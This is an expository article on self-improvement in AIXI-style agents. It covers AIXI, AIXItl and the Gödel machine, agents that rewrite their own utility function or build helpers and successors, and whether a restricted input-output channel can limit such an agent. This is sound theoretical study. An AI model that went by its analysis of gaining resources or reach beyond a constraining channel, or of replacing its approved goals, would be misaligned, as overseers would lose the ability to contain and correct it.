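# Self-improvement in AIXI-style agents and what a restricted input-output channel can limit

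## What AIXI is, and three things that self-improvement can mean

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, and the name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), his symbol for the probability distribution the agent uses. The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. It treats every computer program as a possible description of them, gives more weight to shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward across the programs that still fit its experience. No computer can run AIXI, so theorists use it as a limit to measure runnable agents against. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, places AIXI at the far end of a scale of machine intelligence and compares its distance from practical AI to the distance between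 thermodynamics and a recipe for a combustion engine.

AIXI is also a useful test case for arguments about self-improving machines. Hutter fully specified its rule for choosing actions, so one can ask exactly what would count as changing that rule. AIXI interacts with the world only through a stream of outgoing actions and a stream of incoming data, so one can also ask how much this restricted channel limits an agent that can get things built in the outside world.

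### The loop and the channel

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) models the agent and its environment as two computers that share two tapes. In each cycle of their interaction, the agent writes an action on one tape, the environment reads it and writes a percept on the other, and the agent reads the percept before the next cycle begins. A percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Nonzero rewards can be rare. For example, a chess-playing agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

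Each computer also has a private work tape that the other can neither read nor write. Actions can therefore leave the agent, and percepts reach it, only through the two shared tapes, which together are the channel. The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far, and the agent's decision rule is the fixed procedure that turns a history into the next action. Apart from the reward, the setup is symmetrical, so either computer could be considered the agent. Hutter broke the symmetry on purpose because he expected humans to end up as the environment and wanted them to dictate what is good.

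The width of the channel depends on how many different actions and percepts there are. An agent with two possible actions sends one bit per cycle, and an agent with 256 sends eight. Hutter had a wide channel in mind, modelled on a camera and a monitor, with around 2<sup>16</sup> bits of action and percept per cycle. He assumed a lifetime of up to 2<sup>32</sup> cycles (about four billion), which is far too short for the agent to try every action or meet every percept. But the mathematics requires only that the sets of actions and percepts be finite, so an AIXI that can only answer yes or no is as legitimate as one that paints pictures on a screen.

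### The formula

Suppose first that the agent knows its environment, in the sense that it knows how likely each percept is after each action. Choosing well is then a matter of planning, and decision theory solved that problem in principle decades ago. Hutter's step was to drop the known environment and put in its place a weighted mixture of all computable ones. In the notation of his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), with *a* for actions, *o* for observations and *r* for rewards, AIXI's action in cycle *k* is

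$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program *q* is a hypothesis about the environment that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. The last sum includes only programs that reproduce every percept so far, together with the possible future under consideration. AIXI learns by permanently eliminating programs whose output conflicts with the history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* likens the agent to an ideal scientist whose list of viable theories keeps shrinking. Each program is deterministic, but the environment can still be random, because a noisy environment behaves like a mixture of deterministic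 ones.

Many programs fit any finite history, so the agent weights each program q by 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>, where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Ray Solomonoff devised this scheme in the 1960s for predicting sequences. The weight equals the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so every extra bit halves it. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the idea to Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham's preference for the simplest. A second version uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) points out that the two versions agree up to a constant factor for predicting sequences.

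When Solomonoff's weighting is used only for prediction, its total error is bounded. If a computable process generates a sequence of bits, the predictor's expected squared errors over an infinite run add up to at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest description of that process, give or take a constant. Because this total is finite, the errors must shrink toward zero.

The rest of the formula uses the predictions to choose an action. The bracket adds up the rewards from the current cycle *k* to the last cycle *m*. To its left, the formula alternates between maximising over actions and averaging over the percepts that might follow each action, up to cycle *m*. The order matters because the agent can use earlier percepts to choose later actions.

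Suppose, as a toy example, that only two programs still fit the history. A 10-bit program describes a world in which the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. A 12-bit program describes a world in which the left lever gives 1 and the right lever gives 4. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the agent assigns the two worlds probabilities of 80% and 20%. With one cycle left, the left lever has an expected reward of 1 and the right lever 0.8, so the agent pulls left. With two cycles left, pulling left twice gives 2. Pulling right first gives 0.8 on average, but it also reveals which world the agent is in. The agent then pulls left for 1 in the first world or right again for 4 in the second, so the second pull gives 1.6 on average. The expected total is 2.4, so the agent pulls right first. It explores without any added curiosity bonus, because the information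 increases its expected total reward.

Only the number of remaining cycles changed between the two cases. This number is the horizon, meaning how many future steps of reward the agent counts when it plans, and Hutter calls it the one significant arbitrary choice in the model. A chess player with a horizon of one move would play terribly. An infinite horizon can make an agent postpone its reward forever. Hutter's example is a worker who can take *l* days of paid holiday after every √*l* days of unpaid work. With a known finite lifetime, the best plan is to do all the work first and then take one very long holiday. With no end date, working a little longer before the holiday is always better, so the agent never stops working and never gets any reward. Hutter considers several remedies, including a horizon that grows with the agent's age, but doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

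The word "ideal" also needs qualifying. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture of environments. This makes AIXI optimal for its own starting weights by definition, but it doesn't mean AIXI does well in every environment. Hutter gives the example of two worlds in which the first action decides all later reward. In one, action 0 leads to reward forever and action 1 to none. In the other, the outcomes are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in must still choose, and however intelligent it is, either choice would leave it with no reward in one of them.

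### Why every real agent is an approximation

No computer can evaluate the formula exactly, because the sum over programs has infinitely many terms and no general method can tell whether a given program will ever print its next percept. An agent's actions are limit-computable if some procedure can keep revising its guess and eventually settle on the right action, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Jan Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI's actions are not limit-computable, although Hutter's earlier book page describes them that way. Part of the difficulty is that when two actions have almost the same value, increasingly accurate estimates can keep changing which one ranks higher. Leike and Hutter also showed that a version of AIXI that only has to come within some small margin of the best value avoids this problem and is limit-computable.

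That is still a long way from a working program. Even when the environment is known, the planning tree grows exponentially with the horizon. With two possible actions and two possible percepts per cycle, there are about 1.1 trillion possible futures over 20 cycles. Hutter's computable variant, AIXItl, limits the length and running time of the policies it considers but is still far too slow to be practical. Cruder approximations do run, and by 2012 one of them had learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

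An approximation of AIXI could improve itself by getting a faster processor, but AIXI could not, because its definition assumes unlimited computation. Bill Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015), argues that a real agent should be able to predict that more computing resources would bring it more reward, and that its actions must include ways of getting them. However, the agent can't use its present resources to work out what it would compute with greater ones.

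### Three meanings of self-improvement

AIXI gets better at its tasks as its history grows, but this is ordinary learning. Its formula stays the same while fewer programs remain consistent with its history. Self-improvement means more than this, and writers have used the term for at least three different things.

The classic source is the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't require a program that edits its own code, though readers often imagine one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets it as a claim about a feedback process in technology, which could run through many AI systems, human researchers and computers at once. The process is recursive because each round's gains add to the capacity for the next.

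Self-modification, the popular image of self-improvement, is a change to the agent's own program, whether to its policy, its goal or its model of the world. Such changes need not be improvements. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) puts viruses that rewrite themselves only to escape detection at the lowest level of his classification. The next level is software that tunes itself within a fixed design, where the easy gains soon run out. The highest is software that improves its own ability to improve, and may replace its whole algorithm several times. Nobody had built this last kind when Yampolskiy wrote. By 2026 the idea had become an engineering specification. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) counts a system as recursively self-improving when it modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the updated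 version both for its tasks and for further modifications.

An agent can also improve its equipment without changing its own program. It might order a telescope, write a program that checks proofs, or rent a data centre, and read the results as observations. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which AI systems produce software tools, papers, proofs and simulators that save effort later. They compare it to human culture. People today can do far more than their ancestors could, mostly because of books and instruments rather than genes. Yampolskiy is stricter about what counts as "recursive". In his view, engineering a faster type of memory qualifies, but buying more memory of a type already on sale doesn't, because the buyer gets no better at improving itself.

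The agent can also build other agents. A helper is anything outside an agent that the agent's actions bring about and that serves its goal. A successor is a helper that is itself an agent, built to pursue the first agent's goal as well or better. The simplest successor is a copy. Genewein and colleagues note that software, unlike any animal, can be copied without loss, including everything it has learned. A successor can also have a better design than the original. Yampolskiy recounts an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that if each system can build one slightly more capable than itself, enough generations will lead to superintelligence. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design the next system.

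Other authors define these categories differently. Genewein and colleagues use one category for code and blueprints for better AI systems, whether the system is revising its own design or designing its replacement. That grouping suits a study of the pace of progress, but it is less helpful for a question about one agent's decision rule, because an agent that designs a successor may keep running beside it, unchanged. Recent engineering papers also differ on what counts as part of the agent. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) divides an agent into a foundation model, which does the reasoning, and a "harness" of memory, tools and workflows around it, and counts both as internal to the agent. By that definition, a system that writes itself a new tool has modified itself, whereas in AIXI's setup a tool on the far side of the channel belongs to the environment.

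The shared tapes let us sort these cases by whether a change alters the procedure that turns a history into an action or the percepts that come back. Self-modification replaces the procedure, so the same history can now lead to a different action. A telescope, or a copy of the agent running in another building, changes what the agent will see and what its actions will achieve, and these changes reach the decision rule as further entries in the history. In this sense, only self-modification changes the rule directly. Extra processors installed under the agent's own program are harder to classify, because they leave the program unchanged, but an approximation with time to search further may choose a different action.

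Indirect routes are harder to rule out. A robot built to the agent's instructions could open the cabinet where the agent runs and replace the agent's code. Hutter's diagram doesn't allow this, since the environment can't reach the agent's work tape, and critics have objected that AIXI doesn't include itself in the world it models. The basic definition contains no action by which AIXI could edit its own formula, so studying self-modification in such agents requires extending the definition.

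### The two questions

The first question is whether an AIXI-style agent's decision rule changes when the agent rewrites its program, builds tools or creates successors. Such an agent learns a model of its environment from percepts and plans its actions to maximise expected reward or utility. The rule might stay the same through all of these changes, with each improvement being an action that the rule selected. Or an agent that can rewrite itself might have nothing that could properly be called a fixed rule.

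The second question is whether a narrow channel still limits an agent that can cause tools, computers and better agents to be built on the far side of it. The channel limits what the agent can send and receive in each cycle, but it may not limit what the agent can bring about, because a short message can start a long chain of events and a helper on the far side has its own sensors and outputs.

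## 2000 to 2007: what stays fixed in AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine

AIXI, its computable variant AIXItl and the Gödel machine are three early designs for a general learning agent, and they differ in what can change and what stays fixed. In AIXI, only the beliefs change. In AIXItl, the program that picks the actions can change from one cycle to the next. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in *Gödel Machines* (2003), can replace almost all of its own software, including the part that approves replacements. Hutter and Schmidhuber worked at the same Swiss institute, IDSIA, and Schmidhuber contrasted his machine with the hardwired parts of Hutter's designs.

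### Why AIXI has nothing to gain from a better rule

A policy is a complete rule for acting, with an action for every possible history. Its score is its expected total reward across all computable environments, weighted by the agent's prior, which is the usual name for AIXI's starting weights:

$$V_\xi^\pi=\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

Here π is the policy, ν is an environment, w<sub>ν</sub> is its weight, and V<sub>ν</sub><sup>π</sup> is the policy's expected reward in that environment. AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest score, which makes it Bayes-optimal for its prior. Any rule that might replace AIXI's is also a policy, so switching to it cannot raise the expected reward under AIXI's own prior.

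Learning doesn't change the rule either. With finitely many actions, percepts and cycles, one could in principle write out AIXI's whole policy before the first cycle as a table with one row for each history. In the earlier example of two levers and two remaining cycles, the table needs only three rows: one for the start, one for a first reward of 4 and one for a first reward of 0. The reward changes the agent's beliefs and moves it to another row, but the table stays the same.

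This argument holds only if the horizon, the last cycle that counts, is fixed. If the horizon moves forward as the agent ages, the action that looks best in cycle 10 may differ from the one the agent would have chosen for that cycle at the start. The agent could then gain, by its early standard, from restricting its own later choices. The argument also assumes AIXI's unlimited computation, which no real agent has.

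Hutter compares this kind of optimality to the Bayesian treatment of slot machines with unknown odds. Statisticians assume a starting distribution over the odds, calculate the best sequence of pulls, and accept it as optimal given that assumption. Shane Legg and Hutter later used the same score as a formal measure of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as the upper bound of that measure, but this isn't independent evidence of AIXI's abilities, because AIXI is defined to maximise that measure.

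### How far the optimality depends on the prior

AIXI is optimal by definition, but Hutter also expected it to be "universally optimal", meaning that no other program could learn to solve problems in significantly fewer cycles. He presented this as a claim still to be made precise and proved. His own examples show how little any agent can guarantee. Suppose that exactly one of 256 possible actions earns a reward and the agent has no clue which. Whatever order it tries them in, in some environment it will fail 255 times before finding the right one. The right action can be described in eight bits. A predictor's errors would grow only in proportion to the length of such a description, but an acting agent's errors can grow exponentially with it. With 16-bit actions, the worst case rises to 65,535 failures.

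Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This turned out to be a very weak property. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that every policy has it when the environments include all computable ones, even a policy of never doing anything useful. For any policy and any rival, there is an environment that gives full reward forever if the agent makes the policy's choice at the point where the two first differ, and no reward if it makes the rival's.

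Leike and Hutter's other results concern the choice of universal Turing machine, which sets the prior by determining which programs are short. The choice hardly matters for pure prediction, because switching machines changes the total number of errors by at most a constant, but they showed that AIXI has no such guarantee.

Their main example is the "dogmatic prior", which can be built around any computable policy, such as doing nothing. A suitable choice of universal machine puts about 99% of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the remaining 1% can add at most about 0.01 to the expected value of deviating. If doing nothing has an expected value of 0.05, AIXI will do nothing. Experience can't correct the mistake, because the punishing environment and the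 normal one produce identical percepts as long as the agent follows the policy. AIXI may therefore never learn the results of actions it doesn't take, even though it learns to predict the results of those it does.

With such a prior, AIXI can do worse than chance at a simple task. If the favoured policy guesses only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will keep to it and score one third, while coin tosses would score a half. A one-step horizon prevents this particular failure, because later punishment no longer counts. Leike and Hutter call these universal machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The obvious test is whether two machines can imitate each other with short programs, but it doesn't clearly exclude the bad cases, because the dogmatic machine with 1% of ordinary weight needs only seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine.

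Extra exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent whose long-run average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment. To achieve this, BayesExp has to explore a lot, including by taking actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

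An outside observer with a different prior could reasonably call these additions improvements, but they lower the expected reward or leave it unchanged under AIXI's own prior. A bad prior would therefore keep a bad rule in place.

### AIXItl: a fixed contest between programs

Hutter designed AIXItl to match any agent program that is at most *l* bits long and takes at most *t* steps per cycle. The basic idea is to run all of these programs, roughly 2<sup>*l*</sup> of them, and use the best answer, but it is difficult to tell which answer is best.

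Hutter first considered a version of AIXI that averages only over short, fast models of the environment. The result was disappointing because the agent still searched every line of play by brute force. In chess, it would beat any other brute-force player with reasonable thinking time, but such players are weak. AIXItl therefore searches over complete agent programs, which may use any shortcut that fits within the limits on program length and computation time.

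The ideal way to compare these programs would be the expected future reward of each under AIXI's mixture of environments, but no program can compute that number exactly. Instead, each candidate outputs an action together with a rating, which is its own estimate of that future reward. A useless program could win every comparison by printing an enormous rating, so AIXItl accepts only programs that provably never overrate themselves:

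$$w_k^p\le V_\xi^p(h)\quad\text{for every cycle }k\text{ and every history }h\text{ before it}$$

Here w is the rating that program *p* outputs, and V is the true expected reward from following *p* after that history. A program may underrate itself, so it can safely output zero when it cannot justify a higher rating.

Before the agent's first action, AIXItl generates every binary string of a chosen length, *l*<sub>P</sub>, and interprets each as a possible mathematical proof. It keeps a program if one of the strings is a valid proof that the program never overrates itself, and then discards programs longer than *l* bits. If a remaining program doesn't answer within *t* steps in some cycle, AIXItl assigns it a rating of zero and an arbitrary action for that cycle.

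After this setup, AIXItl repeats the same loop. It passes the latest action and percept to every program on the list and runs each for up to *t* steps. It then performs the action that came with the highest rating and waits for the next percept. The programs keep their working memory between cycles, so they needn't restart their calculations.

Each cycle takes about *t*·2<sup>*l*</sup> steps. With *l* = 20 there are about a million programs to run, and with *l* = 100 about 10<sup>30</sup>. The setup takes even longer, about *l*<sub>P</sub><sup>2</sup>·2<sup>*l*<sub>P</sub></sup> steps according to Hutter and *l*<sub>P</sub>·2<sup>*l*<sub>P</sub></sup> according to Schmidhuber. The difference hardly matters, because proofs of just 1,000 bits (125 bytes) would already mean checking about 10<sup>301</sup> strings. Yet the code for AIXItl is tiny, because it needs little more than the three limits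 and the instructions for the search.

Hutter proved that AIXItl's rating is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. A program that acts brilliantly but can't justify a high rating gets no credit. The proof requirement still allows some good programs. Some programs approximate the best possible value from below for a fixed number of steps and then stop. Their ratings are provably safe and, with enough steps, come as close to the true value as one likes.

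The program that chooses AIXItl's action can change in every cycle. Suppose two programs remain after the setup, one strong in chess openings and the other in endgames. Early in a game, the first outputs a rating of 0.6 and the second 0.4, so AIXItl plays the first program's move. Thirty moves later, the ratings are 0.3 and 0.7, so AIXItl plays the second program's move. Hutter notes that such handovers can be awkward because a player often can't continue someone else's strategy. He expects them to work best between loosely connected episodes, such as separate games.

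AIXItl changed policies by switching between two programs that were on its list from the start, and its instruction to use the highest-rated program stayed the same. Someone who watched only the moves might think that the agent had rewritten itself into a better endgame player. The list, the time limit and the selection step make up the whole agent's decision rule, which still assigns one action to each history.

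*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" under which the proof requirement leaves AIXItl with an empty list. The prior uses a universal machine that searches for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic while it runs other programs. If it found one, it would replace every rating with an impossibly high number. Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, this never happens and the machine behaves normally. But proving that a program never overrates itself would also prove that the search never succeeds, and so that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed in 1931 that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so no program passes, however high the limits on time, length and proofs. Hutter had expected AIXItl to approach AIXI as its limits grow. The paper calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated" and points to a simpler approximation that does approach AIXI where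 AIXItl doesn't.

### The Gödel machine: permission to rewrite by proof

Schmidhuber objected to the parts of AIXItl that never change. Its proof search is hardwired, so the agent must do an enormous fixed amount of computation even when an obvious shortcut exists. In his example, the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly, but AIXItl would get no reward during its long setup. A Gödel machine that started with AIXItl as its policy could find a short proof that it should abandon the setup and press the lever.

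The Gödel machine's initial software has two parts that run side by side. One is a policy for dealing with the environment, which can be any existing learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher that works from a list of axioms. These describe the hardware, the costs and rewards, what is known about the environment, and the utility function, which is usually the expected total reward for the rest of the machine's life. They also describe the initial software itself, which is possible because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

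The searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof that switching to it is worthwhile. The statement it has to prove, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem, has the form

$$u[\text{switch at time }t_1]>u[\text{do not switch at time }t_1]$$

In words, switching to the replacement program at time *t*<sub>1</sub> gives higher expected utility than continuing with the present program, which would go on looking for other replacements. Once the searcher finds a proof of this, the machine checks that *t*<sub>1</sub> hasn't already passed, waits until then, and switches. The replacement program may then rewrite the policy, the proof searcher, or both.

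Schmidhuber proved that any such rewrite is "globally optimal", but the theorem concerns only the choice between switching now and waiting. It does not show that the new program is the best that could exist. Suppose the searcher finds a way to double its own speed, and further searching might turn up a tenfold speed-up. If the first change leaves the search running, the machine can make it now and still find the larger improvement later. If the change would delete the searcher, the machine must first prove that nothing the searcher might have found later would have been worth the wait. Any proof that switching is better covers those later discoveries, because the option of not switching already includes them.

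The Gödel machine's first rewrite affects which later rewrites it will make, and those affect its future reward, so the proof that justifies the first rewrite must account for the whole sequence. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the levels of self-improvement into one. The machine doesn't need a second program to improve the improver, or a third to improve the second.

The optimality theorem follows almost directly from the target theorem, so nearly all the difficulty lies in proving a target theorem. Schmidhuber argues that the machine only needs to show whether rewriting itself is better than carrying on. It doesn't have to calculate the exact value of either option, which would require knowing the value of its own future discoveries. For instance, halving the running time of a subroutine may clearly be worth the short time the change takes, whatever happens afterwards. He also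 allows a weaker target theorem, under which a rewrite only has to be at least as good as carrying on. In one of his examples, the fridge is empty at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. An agent has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it can still show that leaving now is better than staying at home.

### What a machine that waits for proof will miss

The first limit on a Gödel machine is incompleteness. Any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the statement that a particular rewrite is useful may be one of them. The machine must ignore such a rewrite even with unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber acknowledges that one can design environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves any target theorem. He argues that humans couldn't prove those improvements either, and that many famous impossibility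 results concern infinite classes of functions, whereas a real machine faces a limited number of events in a limited lifetime.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) defines a gate as a program that must always stop and either accept or reject a proposed update, and proves that no gate can accept all real improvements and nothing else. The proof constructs an update that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The Gödel machine has more freedom than such a gate because its proof search can continue indefinitely without a verdict. The machine stays unchanged while the search continues. If its axioms are true, it never approves a harmful change, but it may miss many good ones.

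The second limit is the time needed to find proofs. Schmidhuber's searcher tries many proof-writing programs in parallel and gives more time to those with a higher starting probability. If a program with a probability of one in a thousand needs a million steps to produce the proof, the search takes on the order of a billion steps. That is far better than AIXItl's search through every possible string, but only if a suitable program has a reasonable starting probability. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that logical certainty requires a degree of inefficiency "that prevents intelligent behavior".

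Schmidhuber's reply that humans face the same limits is only partly convincing, because people often adopt a new method after trying it, without proof that it will help. His own earlier learners worked this way, changing their learning procedures and later undoing the changes that hadn't led to faster reward. He considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, since trial and error doesn't guarantee that the surviving changes were the best ones. Later researchers have returned to relying on evidence. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical certificate that limits the risk of accepting a bad change, because formal proofs are hard to obtain for systems that learn from noisy data.

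Tests have a different weakness. Moser and colleagues show that an exhaustive check can restore firm guarantees if it covers a limited number of proposals and runs each for a limited time, but these guarantees apply only to the score on that limited test. They construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score. A proof about lifetime utility, if one could be found, would rule out such a chain.

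### What survives a rewrite

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) says that a certified rewrite can alter everything in the Gödel machine's software except the clock and the input from the environment, which the hardware controls. The machine might replace its axioms with more convenient theorems derived from them. It can even change its utility function, provided that the change scores better under the old function. Schmidhuber describes dull environments in which the best plan is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible. There the machine may delete its proof searcher and so lose the ability to improve itself further.

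The machine can therefore remove any part of its software, including the rule for approving changes. The remaining guarantee is that its first rewrite was the better choice according to its original axioms and utility function, taking into account the whole expected future, including later rewrites. The new software need not contain any part of those axioms or that utility function.

Self-improvement also leaves the limits of computability fixed. Lu (2026) proves in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* that an agent limited to a given set of computational resources can't rewrite itself to solve problems that are uncomputable with those resources, even if it changes the procedure by which it improves itself. The theorem doesn't limit speed, so a Gödel machine on an ordinary computer can become vastly faster, but it can't turn itself into exact AIXI, which is uncomputable.

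On deterministic hardware, the Gödel machine's initial memory and processor wiring together determine its output for any sequence of inputs, as well as every rewrite it makes along the way. One could call this relation between inputs and outputs the machine's decision rule, which would then be fixed from the start. But every deterministic computer has a fixed rule in this sense, so the definition doesn't distinguish a machine that rewrites itself from a pocket calculator. The definition also fails if the machine acts on the outside world to improve its own hardware, which Schmidhuber allows. He gives the example of a machine with a lifetime of 100 years that spends ten of them building a faster computer.

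AIXItl and the Gödel machine differ in which instructions remain after a change. AIXItl always keeps its selection loop, whereas the program that chooses a Gödel machine's actions in year 50 may share no line of code with the one that chose them in year 1.

### The three designs compared

| Design | What can change | What cannot change | What authorises a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Its beliefs about the environment | Its prior and the formula that picks the action | Nothing beyond a new percept, which updates the beliefs automatically |
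| AIXItl | Which program supplies the action in each cycle | The list of approved programs after setup, the limits on time and length, and the selection loop | The highest rating among programs that provably never overrate themselves |
| Gödel machine | Its policy, proof searcher, axioms and utility function | The clock and input that the hardware controls, and the limits of computability | A proof from its current axioms that switching has higher expected utility than continuing |

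A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself, but a bad starting point can still harm it, as it can AIXI and AIXItl. AIXI with a dogmatic prior never tries the actions that would expose its mistake, and AIXItl with the Gödel prior has no programs to choose from. A Gödel machine whose axioms wrongly describe a faulty memory chip as reliable could prove that it should move its most important code there. It could change that axiom only after proving from its current axioms, including the false one, that the change would be worthwhile.

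## 2008 to 2012: building a helper as one more action

A Gödel machine must prove that a change to its own code is worthwhile before making it. An agent that builds a machine outside itself needs no such procedure, because its own program doesn't change. It builds the machine through ordinary outputs, such as an order to a supplier or a message to a rented computer. AIXI already chooses its outputs by comparing the rewards they are likely to bring, so it can build tools, computers and other agents even though nothing in its design mentions them.

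AIXI has no better rule to switch to, but it can still benefit from building another machine. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) thought that AIXI would probably produce copies and descendants of itself if it believed they would serve its goals. He also expected weaker approximations of AIXI to improve themselves, since this would increase their reward.

### How a helper enters the calculation

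AIXI can choose to build a helper without having any concept of a tool or a successor. In its formula, the actions are only the symbols that it writes on its own tape. Suppose that writing three particular symbols in a row would cause a workshop to build a robot, which would then pick apples and earn AIXI a reward. In the programs that describe such a world, the three symbols lead to three rewards of zero followed by higher ones. AIXI weights these rewards by the programs' probabilities, adds them up and compares the total with the value of every other plan. If the total is the highest, AIXI writes the first symbol.

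AIXI treats the robot's behaviour as part of the environment. In the standard set-up, an agent's actions affect only the environment (*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, 2016). AIXI maximises over its own future actions and averages over everything else, including the robot's decisions, however elaborate the procedure that produces them. It therefore predicts what the robot will do, and can influence the robot only through the design it orders and the commands it later sends. It is harder to say whether an agent can trust a successor that plans better than it does.

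The set of available actions also stays the same, although their effects can grow. One symbol might do nothing before the robot exists and send the robot to a different orchard afterwards. The decision rule doesn't change either, because AIXI's policy table already has rows for histories in which the robot works and histories in which it breaks down.

### When building is worth the wait

Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 0.2 per step by working directly. It can instead spend three steps building a helper, with no reward in the meantime, and the helper then brings in 0.6 per step. Over ten steps, direct work earns 2.0 and building the helper earns 4.2 (0.6 for each of the last seven steps), so the agent builds the helper.

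With a horizon of four steps, the agent would work directly, because direct work would earn 0.8 and building the helper 0.6. If the horizon were five steps and nothing else changed, the agent would build the helper, because building would earn 1.2 and direct work 1.0.

The helper might not work. Let *p* be the chance that it does, and suppose the agent sees at once whether it has succeeded. If the helper fails, the agent goes back to direct work for the remaining steps. With a horizon of *m* steps, where *m* is more than three, building is the better choice when

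$$0.6\,p\,(m-3)+0.2\,(1-p)(m-3)>0.2\,m,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{1.5}{m-3}$$

Over ten steps, trying to build a helper is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds about 0.21, so a chance of 0.25 is enough.

| Horizon in steps | Reward from direct work | Reward from building, if the helper works | Chance of success above which building pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | None is high enough |
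| 5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.2 | about 0.21 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 58.2 | about 0.015 |

Whether building a helper is worthwhile depends heavily on the agent noticing a failure. If it waited beside a broken helper until the tenth step, building would need about a 0.48 chance of success. AIXI's formula lets the agent respond to a failure sooner, because later actions can depend on earlier percepts.

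For AIXI, *p*, the probability that the helper works, comes from the weights of the programs that still fit its history. Suppose only two are left, a 30-bit program in which the helper works and a 28-bit program in which it fails. The shorter one has four times the weight, so *p* is 0.2 and an agent with a ten-step horizon does the task itself. If the shorter program had 29 bits, *p* would be one third and the agent would build the helper. As with the dogmatic prior, an agent that never builds can't find out that it was too pessimistic.

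The helper in the example need not be intelligent. The 0.6 could come from a windmill, a faster computer or a successor that runs a company. The argument covers all of these, but it takes the numbers as given and doesn't explain the difficult part, which is how the agent knows which outputs would produce a working windmill. How much information those outputs must carry depends on what the environment already contains.

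The agent's rule may also matter less once the helper exists. From the fourth step on, the helper earns all the reward, and the agent could send the same idle symbol until the end. The agent's rule hasn't changed, but the helper, which follows a different procedure, now makes most of the decisions that affect the world. AIXI's rule can stay fixed through almost any amount of change on the other side of the channel. Someone who treats the agent and helper as one system could reasonably object that this system has changed how it decides.

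### Further reach and better thinking

A helper can extend an agent's reach by sensing or acting where the agent can't. It can also improve the agent's thinking by working out something the agent couldn't have worked out in time. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) mentions both benefits as reasons for an agent to change its physical implementation, since it could obtain more computing resources and observe and act on more of its environment. AIXI would benefit only from greater reach.

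Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, points out that AIXI would not need outside aids like calculators or scratchpads because it has unlimited computation. He credits this point to Demski, who calls it the scratchpad problem. Wyeth had tried to imagine a version of AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoning program, but he concluded that AIXI's computing power was too great for the arrangement to be interesting. He thinks that approximations of AIXI may be better for studying the use of limited resources.

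Suppose a locked box gives a reward to any agent that enters the two prime factors of a 20-digit number. A bounded agent that tests a million possible divisors per cycle may need 10,000 cycles, because the smaller factor can be close to ten billion. If this agent can rent a computer that tests ten billion divisors per cycle, it will have the answer after one cycle and can check it with a single multiplication. The rented computer is useless to AIXI, which can enter the factors immediately without it.

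The bounded agent receives the factors as a new entry in its history, so its program picks a better action without being changed. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar effect in current AI models, whose general abilities improve greatly when web searches or software tools supply useful data during use.

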